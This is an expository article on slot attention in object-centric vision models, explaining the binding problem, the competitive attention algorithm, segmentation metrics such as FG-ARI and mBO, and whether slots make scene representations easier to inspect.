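# Slot Attention: How Latent Slots Bind to Objects, and Whether This Makes Scene Representations Easier to Inspect

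## Objects, distributed features and what it means to inspect a representation

Slot attention is a neural network module that condenses the hundreds or thousands of feature vectors computed from an image into a small set of vectors called slots. Each slot can come to represent one part of the scene, ideally one object. The module belongs to object-centric learning, a branch of machine learning that aims to give each object in a scene its own internal representation. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello et al., 2020) introduced the module and tested it on finding objects in images without labels and on predicting properties such as colour and shape for each object.

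Most image networks have no such description. When a network labels a photograph of a desk or answers a question about it, nobody can easily point to the numbers inside the network that stand for the cup. If one slot represented the cup and another the lamp, a person could look at each separately. Whether slots allow this depends on what they replace and on what "inspect" means.

### From pixels to a grid of features

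An image encoder is the part of a network that converts pixels into features. One common kind, the convolutional neural network (CNN), slides small learned filters over the image and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's output. The result is a coarse grid with one vector in each cell. A vision transformer also produces a grid of vectors, but it does so by cutting the image into square patches, converting each patch into a vector, and mixing information between the vectors over many layers. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022), which brought slot attention to ordinary photographs with a model named DINOSAUR, used patches 16 pixels wide, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields a 14-by-14 grid, or 196 vectors.

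Each cell of the grid corresponds to a place. A large cube covers dozens of cells, and a cell at its edge mixes cube with background. If the cube moves left, its description moves into other cells. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) calls such cells "spatial slots" because they share one format but each cell's content depends on its location. Cells on the same object often have similar vectors, so the grouping may be easy to recover, but the grid doesn't represent it explicitly.

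### Red cubes, blue balls and the binding problem

Many networks compress the grid further, into one vector for the whole scene. This vector is usually a distributed representation, in which many units (the individual numbers in the vector) represent each item and each unit helps represent many items. Such a representation needs fewer units than one with a separate unit for every kind of object. For example, CLEVR, a widely used dataset of rendered scenes, has objects in eight colours, three shapes, two materials and two sizes. Giving each of the 96 possible combinations its own unit would take 96 units, but giving each property its own unit takes only 15, and these can also represent combinations absent from the training data.

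Distributed features can become ambiguous when a scene contains more than one object. Suppose four units stand for red, blue, cube and ball, in that order. A red cube gives (1, 0, 1, 0) and a blue ball gives (0, 1, 0, 1), so a scene with both gives the sum, (1, 1, 1, 1). But a blue cube, (0, 1, 1, 0), and a red ball, (1, 0, 0, 1), have the same sum. The vector records that the scene contains red, blue, a cube and a ball, but no later layer can recover from it which colour belongs to which shape. Greff and colleagues illustrate the same point with an apple and a pear. This problem is called the "superposition catastrophe", and a simple form of it goes back to Rosenblatt in 1961.

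A designer can avoid this by adding units for whole combinations, but that brings back the 96. The designer can also reserve the first half of the vector for one object and the second half for another. But then a network that has learned what red looks like in the first half has to learn it again in the second, and the objects have to be put in some order. In *Multi-Object Representation Learning with Iterative Variational Inference*, Greff, Lopez Kaufman and colleagues (2019) criticize flat scene vectors on roughly these grounds, because they don't capture that the objects in a scene are interchangeable and have the same kinds of property.

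Trained networks do more than add codes together, so the pure form of the catastrophe somewhat exaggerates the problem. The same 2019 experiments show a milder version in a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a short vector and learns by reconstructing the image from it. When the VAE was trained on scenes with one object, single units controlled recognisable properties, but when it was trained on scenes with several, changing one unit altered many properties, even across objects. A simple linear readout could still extract some of the objects' properties from the scene vector, but far less accurately than from slots, so the information was present but hard to read separately for each object.

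Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2021) compared slot models with VAEs in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*. They could train one small readout and apply it to every slot. For a VAE's scene vector, the readout had to predict the properties of all the objects at once, and the researchers needed an extra rule to match predictions to objects.

The binding problem is the difficulty of keeping track of which features belong together when they are represented in different parts of a system. In a 2020 survey of the literature, Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber divide it into separating the input into entities, keeping the entities distinct in the representation, and using them to make new inferences. They also argue that the binding problem is the root cause of the failure of neural networks of the time to generalise as people do, but the case for slots doesn't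 depend on this much broader claim. In work on slots, "binding" usually refers more narrowly to the process by which a slot comes to represent one particular part of the input.

### Object files

Human vision has a binding problem too. *The eye that binds* (Reuther, Chakravarthi and Hunt, 2019) summarises Anne Treisman's feature integration theory, which holds that an object's features stay unbound until a person attends to the object, and can swap places with those of other objects before then. In an experiment by Treisman and Schmidt, people saw coloured shapes and numbers for a fifth of a second and then reported things that were not there, such as a small green triangle where the display had a small green circle.

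In 1992 Daniel Kahneman, Treisman and Brian Gibbs proposed that the visual system deals with this by opening an "object file" for each thing it attends to. Green, in *Probing the language of perception*, defines an object file as a perceptual representation that keeps referring to one object over time while retaining its current and recent features. The 1992 evidence came from reaction times. People respond faster and more accurately to a repeated stimulus if it reappears in the same location. Hommel and Keizer (2012), in *Binding Success and Failure*, take this to mean that the first encounter tied the shape to the place.

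Slots borrow the generic format of object files, which can describe a cube, a ball or something nobody has a word for. Locatello and colleagues draw the comparison themselves, noting that every slot has the same format and can bind to any object. The borrowing is partial, because an object file serves largely to track a thing through time, while the original version of slot attention works on a single still image.

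### Slots before slot attention, and capsules

Models with slots already existed in 2019. *MONet* (Burgess, Matthey and colleagues, 2019) separates an image into regions one at a time. An attention network receives the image and a map of what remains unexplained, and outputs a mask for one region. A VAE shared by all slots encodes that region into a slot and reconstructs it. The model then removes the region from the map and repeats, and the last slot takes whatever is left. IODINE, by Greff, Lopez Kaufman and colleagues, works on all its slots at once. It starts from an arbitrary guess, decodes every slot into a partial picture and a mask, compares the combined picture with the original, and uses the errors to adjust the slots, repeating this several times per image. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Object Representations for Video Sequences* (2020) points out that the two models generate images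 from slots in the same way and differ only in how they arrive at the slots.

Such a model can learn to separate objects without being told what an object is, because splitting an image along its objects makes it easier to reconstruct, at least in simple rendered rooms. Burgess and colleagues tested this by supplying the masks themselves. Their VAE reconstructed scenes best when each mask covered one true element of the scene, such as an object or a wall, worse when a single mask covered everything, and worst when the masks came from a different scene.

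The drawback of both models is that they encode and decode repeatedly. Slot attention uses a single encoding step, in which the slots compete for the image's features over a few rounds. Locatello and colleagues report that training on CLEVR6 (CLEVR scenes with at most six objects) took about 24 hours on eight GPUs, compared with about seven days for IODINE.

Capsules are an older idea that is easy to confuse with slots. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, define a capsule as a group of neurons whose joint activity describes one specific type of thing. The top layer of their digit-reading network has ten capsules, one per digit. The length of a capsule's vector gives the probability that its digit is present, and the direction encodes how the digit looks, including its width and slant. Each capsule therefore represents the same digit in every image. However,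 the design assumes at most one thing of a given type at any location, and the training images never contained the same digit twice. Slots don't need this assumption because they are not tied to object types, so two identical red cubes can go into two slots. For the same reason, "slot 3" has no fixed meaning. It may hold a cube in one image and a ball in the next, so a person has to check what it holds in each image.

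### Measuring the match between slots and objects

To find out what a slot holds, people usually look at its mask. Models with slot attention can produce two kinds of mask. The attention mask shows how strongly the slot attention module assigns each image location to the slot. The decoder mask, or alpha mask, shows how much the slot contributes to each location of the reconstructed image. Researchers compare either kind with the objects' true outlines in datasets that include them.

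The most common score is the foreground adjusted Rand index, FG-ARI. It treats each mask as a group of pixels and asks, for every pair of pixels, whether the true grouping and the predicted one agree on putting the two together or keeping them apart. A correction then subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce. Write $N$ for the number of all pairs of pixels, $P$ for the pairs that lie within one true object, $Q$ for the pairs that lie within one predicted mask, and $S$ for the pairs that do both. Chance alone would make $S$ equal to $E = PQ/N$ on average. The formula, which Dittadi and colleagues set out in terms of pixel counts, then comes to

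$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{S - E}{(P + Q)/2 - E}.$$

Suppose a cube and a ball cover four pixels each. Slot A's mask covers the whole cube and one pixel of the ball, and slot B's mask covers the other three pixels of the ball. Eight pixels make 28 pairs, and the two groupings agree on 21 of them, so the uncorrected index is 0.75. Nine pairs are together in both groupings, 12 are together in the true objects, and 13 are together in the predicted masks. That makes $E$ about 5.57 and the ARI (9 − 5.57) / (12.5 − 5.57), or about 0.49. A perfect match scores 1 and random groupings average 0. Foreground ARI uses only pixels that belong to true objects. On CLEVR6, IODINE and slot attention both reach about 0.99, and MONet reaches 0.96.

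Unlike FG-ARI, mean best overlap (mBO) counts background pixels. For each true object, it takes the predicted mask with the largest overlap and divides the number of pixels in both by the number in either, then averages the results across objects. In the toy image, the cube scores 4/5 and the ball 3/4, so mBO is 0.775. If slot A's mask expands to cover five background pixels, the cube's score drops to 4/10 and mBO to 0.575, while FG-ARI stays at 0.49.

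On photographs, mBO has two versions, because the true masks can outline either single objects or whole classes. If one slot covers two cups of equal size, the instance version gives 0.5 and the class version gives 1. *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* (2025) still reports both for PASCAL VOC and COCO, two standard photograph collections. A score can be hard to judge on an unfamiliar dataset, so *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* adds a deliberately simple baseline that divides every image into regular blocks.

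### Three things "inspectable" can mean

Suppose a model answers questions about images and displays each of its slots as a mask. One mask highlights a red cube and another a blue ball. When asked for the colour of the cube, the model answers "red". A person looking at the masks will probably draw three separate conclusions, each of which needs its own test: that the cube has its own slot, that this slot describes the cube, and that the answer came from it.

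The claim that a slot matches one object is about the masks, and FG-ARI and mBO measure it differently. It fails if one slot covers both the cube and the ball, or if several slots divide the cube among them (fragmentation).

A mask shows where a slot's weight lies in the image, but the slot is a vector that can also hold other information. The claim that a slot contains only information about the region its mask shows therefore needs a separate test. One way to test it is to train a small classifier to predict the ball's colour from the cube's slot alone. If the classifier beats guessing, the slot has leakage, meaning that it contains information about something outside its region. The test scenes have to be chosen with some care, because if cubes and balls always had matching colours, the classifier would succeed without any leakage.

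The remaining claim concerns reliance, the degree to which the model's output depends on a given slot. If the display is a good guide, removing or replacing the cube's slot should change the answer about the cube, while doing the same to the ball's slot should not. Scoring masks can't test this, because reliance depends on what the later layers do with the slots. In 2020, Locatello and colleagues recommended looking at attention masks to check whether the module had specialised in unwanted ways, but wrote that more work was needed on the value of attention for explaining a network's predictions.

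A model can pass any of these tests and fail another. Its masks could trace every outline exactly while the cube's slot also encoded the colour of the ball. Or the masks could be accurate and each slot could encode only its own object, but the model could still answer "red" because most of the cubes in its training pictures were red.

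## How slots compete for the parts of an image

In the 2020 experiments on CLEVR, the encoder supplied one feature for each position on a 128 by 128 grid, or 16,384 in all, and the slot attention module condensed them into seven slots. The slots begin as random noise, and a short calculation, repeated three times, turns them into descriptions of different parts of the image. Most of that calculation is ordinary attention, which transformers use to pass information between vectors. Changing one normalisation in it makes the slots compete.

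### The algorithm

Locatello and colleagues draw every slot's starting value from one Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, whose mean and spread the network learns. The slots start out different but share the same parameters, so a user can add slots after training by drawing more samples. Giving each slot its own distribution helped slightly when the model learned from labels, hurt when it learned without them, and made it impossible to add slots later. *Smoothing Slot Attention Iterations and Recurrences* (2025) describes two later designs that replace this starting point. One learns several Gaussians. The other makes a draft set of slots, swaps them for the closest prototypes in a learned codebook, and runs the rounds again from there.

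Each round begins by scoring how well every slot matches every feature. Write $x_i$ for feature $i$ and $s_j$ for slot $j$. A learned linear map $k$ turns the feature into a "key", and another, $q$, turns the slot into a "query" with the same number of entries, $D$. Their score is the dot product (multiply matching entries and add up the results), which is large when the two vectors point the same way. A softmax then converts the scores into weights:

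$$M_{i,j} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\, k(x_i)\cdot q(s_j), \qquad \mathrm{attn}_{i,j} = \frac{e^{M_{i,j}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{M_{i,l}}}.$$

The denominator sums over the $K$ slots, so each feature's weights across the slots add up to one. A slot can therefore gain weight on a feature only if other slots lose it. The module also cannot ignore any part of the image, because the full weight of every feature is distributed among the slots.

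Next, each slot collects information from the features in proportion to its weights. A third linear map, $v$, turns each feature into a "value", and the slot receives the weighted mean of these values:

$$u_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} W_{i,j}\, v(x_i), \qquad W_{i,j} = \frac{\mathrm{attn}_{i,j}}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} \mathrm{attn}_{l,j}}.$$

A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that blends an old state with new input in learned proportions, combines the old slot with the weighted mean $u_j$. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer then computes a correction, which is added to the GRU's output. All slots share the same GRU and MLP. The module also uses layer normalisation, which rescales the entries of each vector to a standard mean and spread. It normalises the features once and the slots at the start of every round. The slots are final after three rounds.

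Ordinary attention from slots to features would use the same scores but take the softmax over the $N$ features. Each slot's weights would then sum to one across the image, independently of the other slots, so every slot could attend to the same object. When Locatello and colleagues tried this version, performance fell sharply, both at finding objects without labels and at predicting their properties.

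"Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention" proves that shuffling the features leaves the output unchanged, and that shuffling the starting slots shuffles the finished slots in the same way. The order of the features therefore carries no information about where in the image they came from, so the encoder has to add it. The encoder describes each position by its distances to the four borders of the image and adds a learned projection of those four numbers to the feature. Because the slots are interchangeable, which slot gets which object depends only on their random starting values.

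### Four features and two slots

A small example shows what the softmax over slots does. In it, the three linear maps leave their input unchanged, there is no factor $1/\sqrt{D}$, and the weighted mean is the whole update, with no GRU or MLP. The image has four features, two at (2, 0) from object A and two at (0, 2) from object B. Slot 1 starts at (0.8, 0.2) and slot 2 at (0.6, 0.4), so both start closer to A's features than to B's.

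For a feature of A, slot 1 scores 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and slot 2 scores 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The softmax turns these scores into shares of 0.60 and 0.40. For a feature of B, the scores are 0.4 and 0.8, and the shares swap. Slot 2 is also closer to A than to B, but it gets the larger share of B because its preference for A is weaker than slot 1's. The weighted means are now (1.20, 0.80) for slot 1 and (0.80, 1.20) for slot 2, so after one round slot 2 is closer to B.

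| Round | Softmax over slots: slot 1's share of A | Softmax over slots: slot 2's share of B | Ordinary attention: slot 1's weight on A | Ordinary attention: slot 2's weight on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

With competition, the shares level off at about 0.98, and each object has its own slot. With ordinary attention, each slot moves toward the object it weighted more heavily at the start. In the first round, slot 1 puts 0.77 of its weight on the two features of A, and slot 2 puts 0.60 there. Both weights rise from round to round, so both slots end up describing A and neither describes B.

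The softmax over slots doesn't guarantee that the slots separate, though. If the features are half as long, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), slot 1's share of A falls from 0.55 to 0.52 to 0.51, and the two slots merge at the average of the whole image. Shorter vectors give smaller scores, so a small difference between the slots halves in every round instead of doubling as it did with the original features. The learned linear maps in the real module can adjust the scale of the scores and determine which differences between features affect them.

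### Training by reconstruction

Nothing in these steps refers to objects. Locatello and colleagues write that the module does not distinguish between clustering objects, colours or regions of space, so the training task must lead it to specialise in objects. In their unsupervised experiments, the task is to reconstruct the input image from the slots alone.

The decoder renders each slot separately. It copies the slot's vector to every position of a small grid, adds position information, and passes the grid through a CNN that it shares between all slots. The output has four numbers per pixel, three for colour and one for how strongly the slot lays claim to that pixel. A softmax over slots turns the fourth number into the decoder mask $m_j$. With $r_j$ for the colours that slot $j$ produces, the reconstruction is

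$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j=1}^{K} m_j \odot r_j,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Training reduces the mean squared difference between $\hat{x}$ and the input, and adjusts the encoder, the slot attention module and the decoder together.

A slot in these models has only 64 numbers, and the decoder decodes each slot without access to the others. If a red cube is split between two slots, both have to store its colour, material and position. Storing the cube in one slot takes less capacity, which is consistent with the finding that MONet's VAE reconstructed scenes best from the true masks. But this argument is about efficiency, so it is weaker if the slots are large enough or the decoder is powerful enough.

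The training signal passes backwards through every round, which makes it fragile. In *Object Representations as Fixed Points*, Chang, Griffiths and Levine (2022) measured how strongly one round amplifies small changes in the slots. They found that this amplification grew during training, which makes training unstable. Their solution is to run the rounds without tracking gradients until the slots have nearly stopped changing, then run one more round and train through only that one. This takes one additional line of code. In SLATE, a model that combines slot attention with a transformer decoder, the change reduced reconstruction error almost sevenfold in one case and removed the need to tune the number of rounds.

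### What the 2020 experiments found

Locatello and colleagues used FG-ARI to score the decoder masks on three synthetic datasets. The masks scored 98.8% on CLEVR6, 91.3% on Multi-dSprites (flat shapes that often overlap) and 99.5% on Tetrominoes (images of three Tetris-like blocks). Two earlier models, IODINE and MONet, had reached 76.7% and 90.4% on Multi-dSprites. Slot Attention was therefore only slightly more accurate than the best earlier model, and its larger gain was in speed.

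In a control experiment, the researchers replaced slot attention with an ordinary MLP that maps the whole feature grid to a fixed, ordered list of slots, and kept the rest of the model. FG-ARI dropped to 60.4% on CLEVR6 and 25.1% on Tetrominoes, so reconstructing the image from separately decoded slots is not enough by itself to separate objects reliably. Slot attention did not need colour on CLEVR6, where it still scored 98.5% on a greyscale version. It scored 69.4% on white shapes against a black background, where overlapping shapes have no visible boundary.

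A model trained with seven slots and three rounds on scenes of up to six objects also segmented scenes of up to ten objects well when it ran with 11 slots. Extra rounds at test time improved the scores, especially in crowded scenes. The attention masks show why the rounds help. After the first round, a single slot still covers parts of several objects, but by the second the slots have largely specialised. Training with more than three rounds was less useful because it slowed learning.

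In a supervised test, the model predicted each object's properties from its slot, without seeing any masks in training. Its average precision was 94.3% when only shape, colour, size and material had to be right, but 10.8% when the predicted position also had to lie within 0.25 of the true one, on axes running from −3 to 3. Its attention masks reached an ARI of 78.0% on full CLEVR, so the model learned to separate objects when trained only on labels, though less cleanly than when trained on reconstruction.

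Two of the failures matter for anyone who wants to inspect slots. One of the five training runs on Tetrominoes cut every image into stripes, and Locatello and colleagues left it out of the 99.5%. They considered such runs easy to catch because the reconstruction error was much higher, but *Unlocking Slot Attention by Changing Optimal Transport Costs* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) later reported runs that divided images into fixed regions and still reconstructed them with low error. The other failure is that most runs on CLEVR6 spread the background evenly over all the slots. FG-ARI ignores background pixels, so the 98.8% doesn't reflect this.

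### When two slots are the same

Competition amplifies differences between slots, so it can't separate slots that start out identical. Suppose both slots in the worked example start at (0.7, 0.3). Every feature divides its weight equally between them, both slots move to (1, 1), and they stay there however many rounds follow. The module applies the same update rule to every slot, so identical slots always receive identical updates.

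Random starts rule out exact ties, but near ties are almost as bad because they break slowly. If slot 1 starts at (0.701, 0.299) and slot 2 at (0.7, 0.3), slot 1's share of A is 0.502 after three rounds and 0.73 after ten. Slots that start apart can also become alike. Zhang and colleagues point to an earlier finding on video, where a model had five slots for two objects and the three spare slots became nearly identical. When several new objects then enter the scene, those three slots all respond in the same way, and at best they all bind to the same new object.

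Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving quantities from sources to destinations at the lowest total cost. Here the features are the sources and the slots are the destinations. The cost of moving a feature to a slot is low if the two match well, and each slot has a limited capacity. Slot attention already does part of this calculation. It normalises the weights over the slots and then over the features, as in the first steps of the Sinkhorn algorithm, which repeats the two normalisations until both hold at once.

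Sinkhorn is fast because it solves a softened version of the transport problem, which favours spreading each image feature over several slots. This softening also leaves ties between slots in place. An exact solver breaks ties because it assigns most features entirely to a single slot. But it is slow, and small changes in the costs usually don't change its answer, so it gives the network no gradient to learn from.

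MESH keeps Sinkhorn but changes the costs. It adds a tiny amount of random noise to them, adjusts them in up to about four small steps that reduce the entropy of the resulting weights, and then runs Sinkhorn on the new costs. Entropy measures how evenly the weights are spread. For a feature with two slots, it is highest at (0.5, 0.5) and zero at (1, 0). Each step has a fixed length, so when only the noise separates two slots, the steps enlarge that difference until the tie breaks. This allows all the slots to start from the same vector.

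On ClevrTex, a version of CLEVR with varied textures, MESH raised FG-ARI from 52.8% to 79.0%. On pairs of video frames taken far apart, in which new objects often appeared, MESH raised it from 69.6% to 92.9%. Adding learned noise directly to the slots, a simpler fix, reached 84.7%. All of these tests used synthetic data. MESH also makes each slot's attention mask cover only a small spot inside its object, while the decoder mask covers the whole object. This is possible because the encoder has already mixed information from the entire object into the features at that spot, so an attention mask is not a reliable outline of what a slot contains.

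Breaking a tie between two slots on the same object helps when another object has no slot. When there are more slots than objects, merging the two helps instead. Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026) note in *When Slots Compete* that the update rule never combines such slots, so they add a step that does. It computes the overlap between every pair of attention masks. As long as the largest overlap exceeds a threshold, it replaces that pair of slots with their average, weighted by how much of the image each one held. Adding this step to DINOSAUR raised the instance version of mBO on PASCAL VOC from 44.0 to 47.8.

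Neither treatment helps when one feature belongs to several things. The softmax over slots divides up features, which divides up the scene only if each feature comes mainly from one object. Houba (2026), in *When Attention Collapses*, tested signals that add together, such as overlapping sound waves, with one source five to ten times stronger than the rest. Every feature then contains the strong source, so slots that take different features can still describe the same source. In 22% to 32% of synthetic mixtures, two or more active slots had their peak attention on the same feature. Houba cut this rate to between 1% and 7% by processing the slots one after another and down-weighting features that earlier slots had already explained, much as MONet does with regions of an image. The 2020 design works on images in large part because solid objects mostly occupy separate regions.

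### How much the competition does alone

The full module adds learned parts to the competition: three linear maps, a GRU, an MLP and layer normalisation. In *Understanding Clustering in Slot Attention via Particle Dynamics*, Joy, Rasal and colleagues (2026) removed all of them, leaving only the update in the worked example. They call this simplified slot attention, and treat the slots as particles that move under the pull of the fixed features.

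They tested it on PASCAL VOC with features from DINO, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images, whose weights they kept frozen. Each method grouped 196 patch features into six slots, and a decoder learned to reconstruct the features from the slots. For comparison, they also tried k-means, a standard clustering method that repeatedly assigns each point to its nearest centre and then moves each centre to the average of its points.

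| Grouping method | Attention-mask mBO | Decoder-mask mBO | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full slot attention | 38.3 | 35.3 | 0.382 |
| Simplified slot attention | 37.4 | 32.2 | 0.390 |
| Soft k-means | 33.5 | 29.9 | 0.417 |
| k-means | 30.5 | 27.5 | 0.425 |
| Simplified, with a weighted sum | 19.2 | 22.2 | 0.464 |

The learned parts raised the attention-mask score by less than one point. Because the encoder was frozen and the simplified module has nothing to train, reconstruction can't have shaped that module's attention masks, which follow from the DINO features and the clustering rule. The full module scored three points higher on decoder masks, and its reconstructions were slightly better, so the learned parts seem to improve what the slots contain more than how they divide the image.

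Locatello and colleagues found the opposite in 2020, when nearly the same reduction lowered FG-ARI on CLEVR6 from 98.8% to 75.5%. Their encoder had to learn its features from scratch, together with the module. The most likely explanation for the difference is that DINO already gave patches of the same object similar vectors, which the learned parts have to do on CLEVR6. The match between the simplified and full modules is also weaker evidence than a match at 98.8% would have been, because with an mBO of 38, neither does the task very well.

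*Inverted-Attention Transformers can Learn Object Representations* starts from a standard transformer and looks for the smallest change needed to match slot attention's performance on seven image and video datasets. Inverting the attention so that the slots compete for the inputs was enough to make the transformer competitive in several domains. This is evidence that the competition matters, but it does not show that learning is unnecessary, because a transformer has many learned parts.

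### Slots as cluster centres

The resemblance to clustering can be made exact. Soft k-means lets each point divide its weight among the centres, more to the near ones, and then moves each centre to its weighted mean. Simplified slot attention does the same with dot products in place of distances. The weight that soft k-means gives to centre $s_j$ for point $x_i$ is proportional to $e^{-\beta\|s_j - x_i\|^2}$, where $\beta$ sets how sharply the weights favour the nearest centre. Multiplying out the exponent gives

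$$-\beta\|s_j - x_i\|^2 = 2\beta\, s_j\cdot x_i - \beta\|s_j\|^2 - \beta\|x_i\|^2.$$

The last term is the same for every slot, so it cancels in the softmax. If all the slots have the same length, the middle term cancels too, and the two methods assign points identically. Otherwise, soft k-means penalises long slots. Slot attention has no such penalty, so long slots have an advantage on every feature they point towards. On PASCAL VOC, the dot product scored about four points of mBO higher than soft k-means, and Joy and colleagues report that soft k-means tended to produce overly coarse groups.

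Statisticians describe soft clustering as expectation maximisation, which alternates between assigning points to the distributions in a mixture and refitting those distributions. *Attention* (2023) equates the basic slot update with one such step on a mixture of Gaussians. Krimmel, Achterhold and Stueckler (2024), in *Attention Normalization Impacts Cardinality Generalization in Slot Attention*, prefer a mixture of distributions on a sphere, where only direction matters, because slot attention computes its scores with dot products. In both versions, the refitting step produces each cluster's centre and the fraction of the data it holds, but slot attention keeps only the centre.

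That loss comes from the weighted mean. A slot at (2, 0) looks the same whether it holds one feature or a thousand. A weighted sum grows with the number of features, but in the simplified module it makes small slots shrink until they hold almost nothing, because a small slot gets low scores and low scores make it smaller. Suppose that in the worked example slot 2 holds 5% of every feature and slot 1 holds the other 95%. A weighted sum puts slot 2 at (0.2, 0.2) and slot 1 at (3.8, 3.8). In the next round slot 2 scores so much lower that its share falls below 0.1%. In a simulation by Joy and colleagues with ten slots and 1,000 random points, only one slot was left by the twelfth round. On an image of a cat, two were left, one for the cat and one for the background. The weighted-sum version still had the highest FG-ARI of all the methods on PASCAL VOC when they scored its attention masks, 0.499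 against 0.186 for full slot attention, again because FG-ARI ignores the background.

Dividing by the slot's total weight prevents this, because the slot's length no longer depends on that total. With the 95–5 split, the weighted mean puts both slots at (1, 1), so the weak slot survives, but as an exact copy of the strong one. *Dual-State Slot Attention* (2026) identifies this as a problem in video. While an object is hidden, its slot receives uniformly weak weights, and the second normalisation scales them up until they match those of the dominant slot, so over many frames the slot stops representing its object.

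Krimmel and colleagues found that the weighted mean also makes it harder to add slots after training. Models trained on CLEVR6 with seven slots segmented objects less accurately when run with more than nine, which qualifies the good results with 11 slots from 2020. Dividing the weighted sum by the number of features in the image, instead of by the slot's own weight, largely removed the decline. Slots don't become inactive in this version, probably because the full module rescales every slot before scoring it. When models trained on images of scanned objects were run with 24 slots on much more crowded scenes, the change raised FG-ARI from 0.741 to 0.797. However, two of the five CLEVR runs with the change divided the images into regions instead of objects, while none of the five with the weighted mean did.

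Joy and colleagues also looked for an energy function, a single quantity that every round reduces, since this would explain where the slots come to rest. They found one for the weighted-sum version:

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \|s_j\|^2 - \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, s_j\cdot x_i + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\log w_{ij},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the share of feature $i$ that slot $j$ holds. Choosing the best weights for fixed slots gives the softmax, and choosing the best slots for fixed weights gives the weighted sum, so neither step can raise $E$. When $\beta$ is very large, splitting a group of features into two lowers the energy if the dot products between the two halves add up to a negative number. This says which features belong together, but it says so for the version whose slots die. For fixed slots, the weighted-mean version assigns features by the same rule, yet it then moves the slots differently,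 and Joy and colleagues have no energy function for it. Their experiments also cover only one dataset, one set of frozen features and three training runs per method, and they offer their account of the GRU, as a brake that keeps each round from moving a slot too far, as an untested hypothesis. For the full module, Chang and colleagues observed that the slots do nearly stop changing as the rounds go on, but no theorem guarantees it.

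## The view that slots can be inspected as they stand

The most direct case for slots is that people can inspect them as they come out of the module, without first translating them into named concepts. It has three premises:

1. Competition divides the image among the slots, so each slot has a region that a person can see.
2. The slots share one format, so a readout that works on one slot works on all of them.
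3. The slots are a bottleneck, a narrow stage through which all information about the image must pass to reach the output.

If all three premises hold, whatever the model uses must be in the slots, so inspecting the slots shows what the model represents. Locatello and colleagues stated each premise in 2020, though not as one argument. Each depends on design choices that differ in many later models.

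### What the premises require

Each slot can have its own region only if the softmax runs over the slots and the input can be divided. The overlapping signals that Houba tested don't meet the second condition.

The features also have to be local, but in a vision transformer every patch has exchanged information with the others before the slots start competing. In *More Structure, Not More Capacity*, Li, Chapin and colleagues (2026) tested slots on a simulated robot arm that has to carry a red cube to a target. They gave the same control network either seven slots per camera or one DINO vector per camera. It succeeded in 55.0% of trials with slots and 32.6% with the single vectors. They argue that each patch is assigned to one slot, so no slot can take in the whole image, and the controller can't rely on coincidences across the scene. In one example, some slots cover the cube, the goal marker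 and the arm, while another covers 122 of the 196 patches, mostly table. The success rates are good evidence that slots help the controller. They are weaker evidence about what a slot contains, because the softmax can split a patch among several slots and DINO has already mixed information across patches.

The shared format comes from shared parameters. In the 2020 property-prediction experiment, it allowed one small MLP to describe whichever object a slot held. In *LinSlot*, Gandhi, Giri and colleagues (2026) looked for a stricter regularity. They took two images that differ in one property of one object, such as a cube that is red in the first and blue in the second, and subtracted the cube's first slot from its second. If the regularity holds, the difference should point the same way for any object that goes from red to blue. On an easy version of CLEVR, two estimates of the same change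 had a cosine similarity of 0.66, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Changes in different properties scored 0.22. On scenes of scanned objects, with another model, the figures were only 0.22 and 0.10, which Gandhi and colleagues attribute to slots that covered too much or too little. Slots therefore seem to have something like a red-to-blue direction, but finding it took pairs of images made for the purpose, and nobody could find it by looking at a slot.

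The readout must also work with the slots in any order. The model in *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2026) passes slots to a logic network whose inputs each correspond to a particular part of the image. On two reasoning tasks, accuracy fell by 28.2 and 26.7 points when the researchers stopped sorting the slots by position.

The bottleneck premise holds in the 2020 autoencoder, whose decoder receives only the slots. It often fails in robot controllers. The controller that Li, Chapin and colleagues tested also receives the arm's joint positions and the goal's location, and its success rate fell from 55.0% to 31.0% without the goal's location. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (2026) describes a planning model whose slots matched objects poorly. Hiding some slots during training and making the model predict them raised its success rate from 73.3% to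 85.3%, but only when the model also received readings of the robot's own position. The researchers suspect that the model used those readings as a shortcut, which someone inspecting only the slots would miss. A model with better slots reached 84.7% without hidden-slot training or position readings.

Image generators can also receive information that bypasses the slots. *Slot-Guided Adaptation of Pre-trained Diffusion Models for Object-Centric Learning and Compositional Generation* (Akan and Yemez, 2025) uses slots to steer Stable Diffusion, an existing image generator, and adds a "register" token that stores information about the overall scene. The token is the average of either the slots or the original image features. If it is computed from the features, it gives the generator information that did not pass through the slots.

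Even a perfect bottleneck guarantees only that the output depends on the slots as a group. The output might still not depend on the particular slot a person is inspecting.

### Masks and single slots

Much of the early evidence for this view consists of pictures, such as the attention masks from 2020 that sharpen between the first and second rounds. On some very difficult scenes with up to ten objects, the slots separated the objects less clearly, and some of the predicted properties were wrong. Extra rounds seemed to improve both the masks and the predictions. A link between blurred masks and wrong predictions would help an inspector, but the evidence for it here is a few images that the researchers picked by hand.

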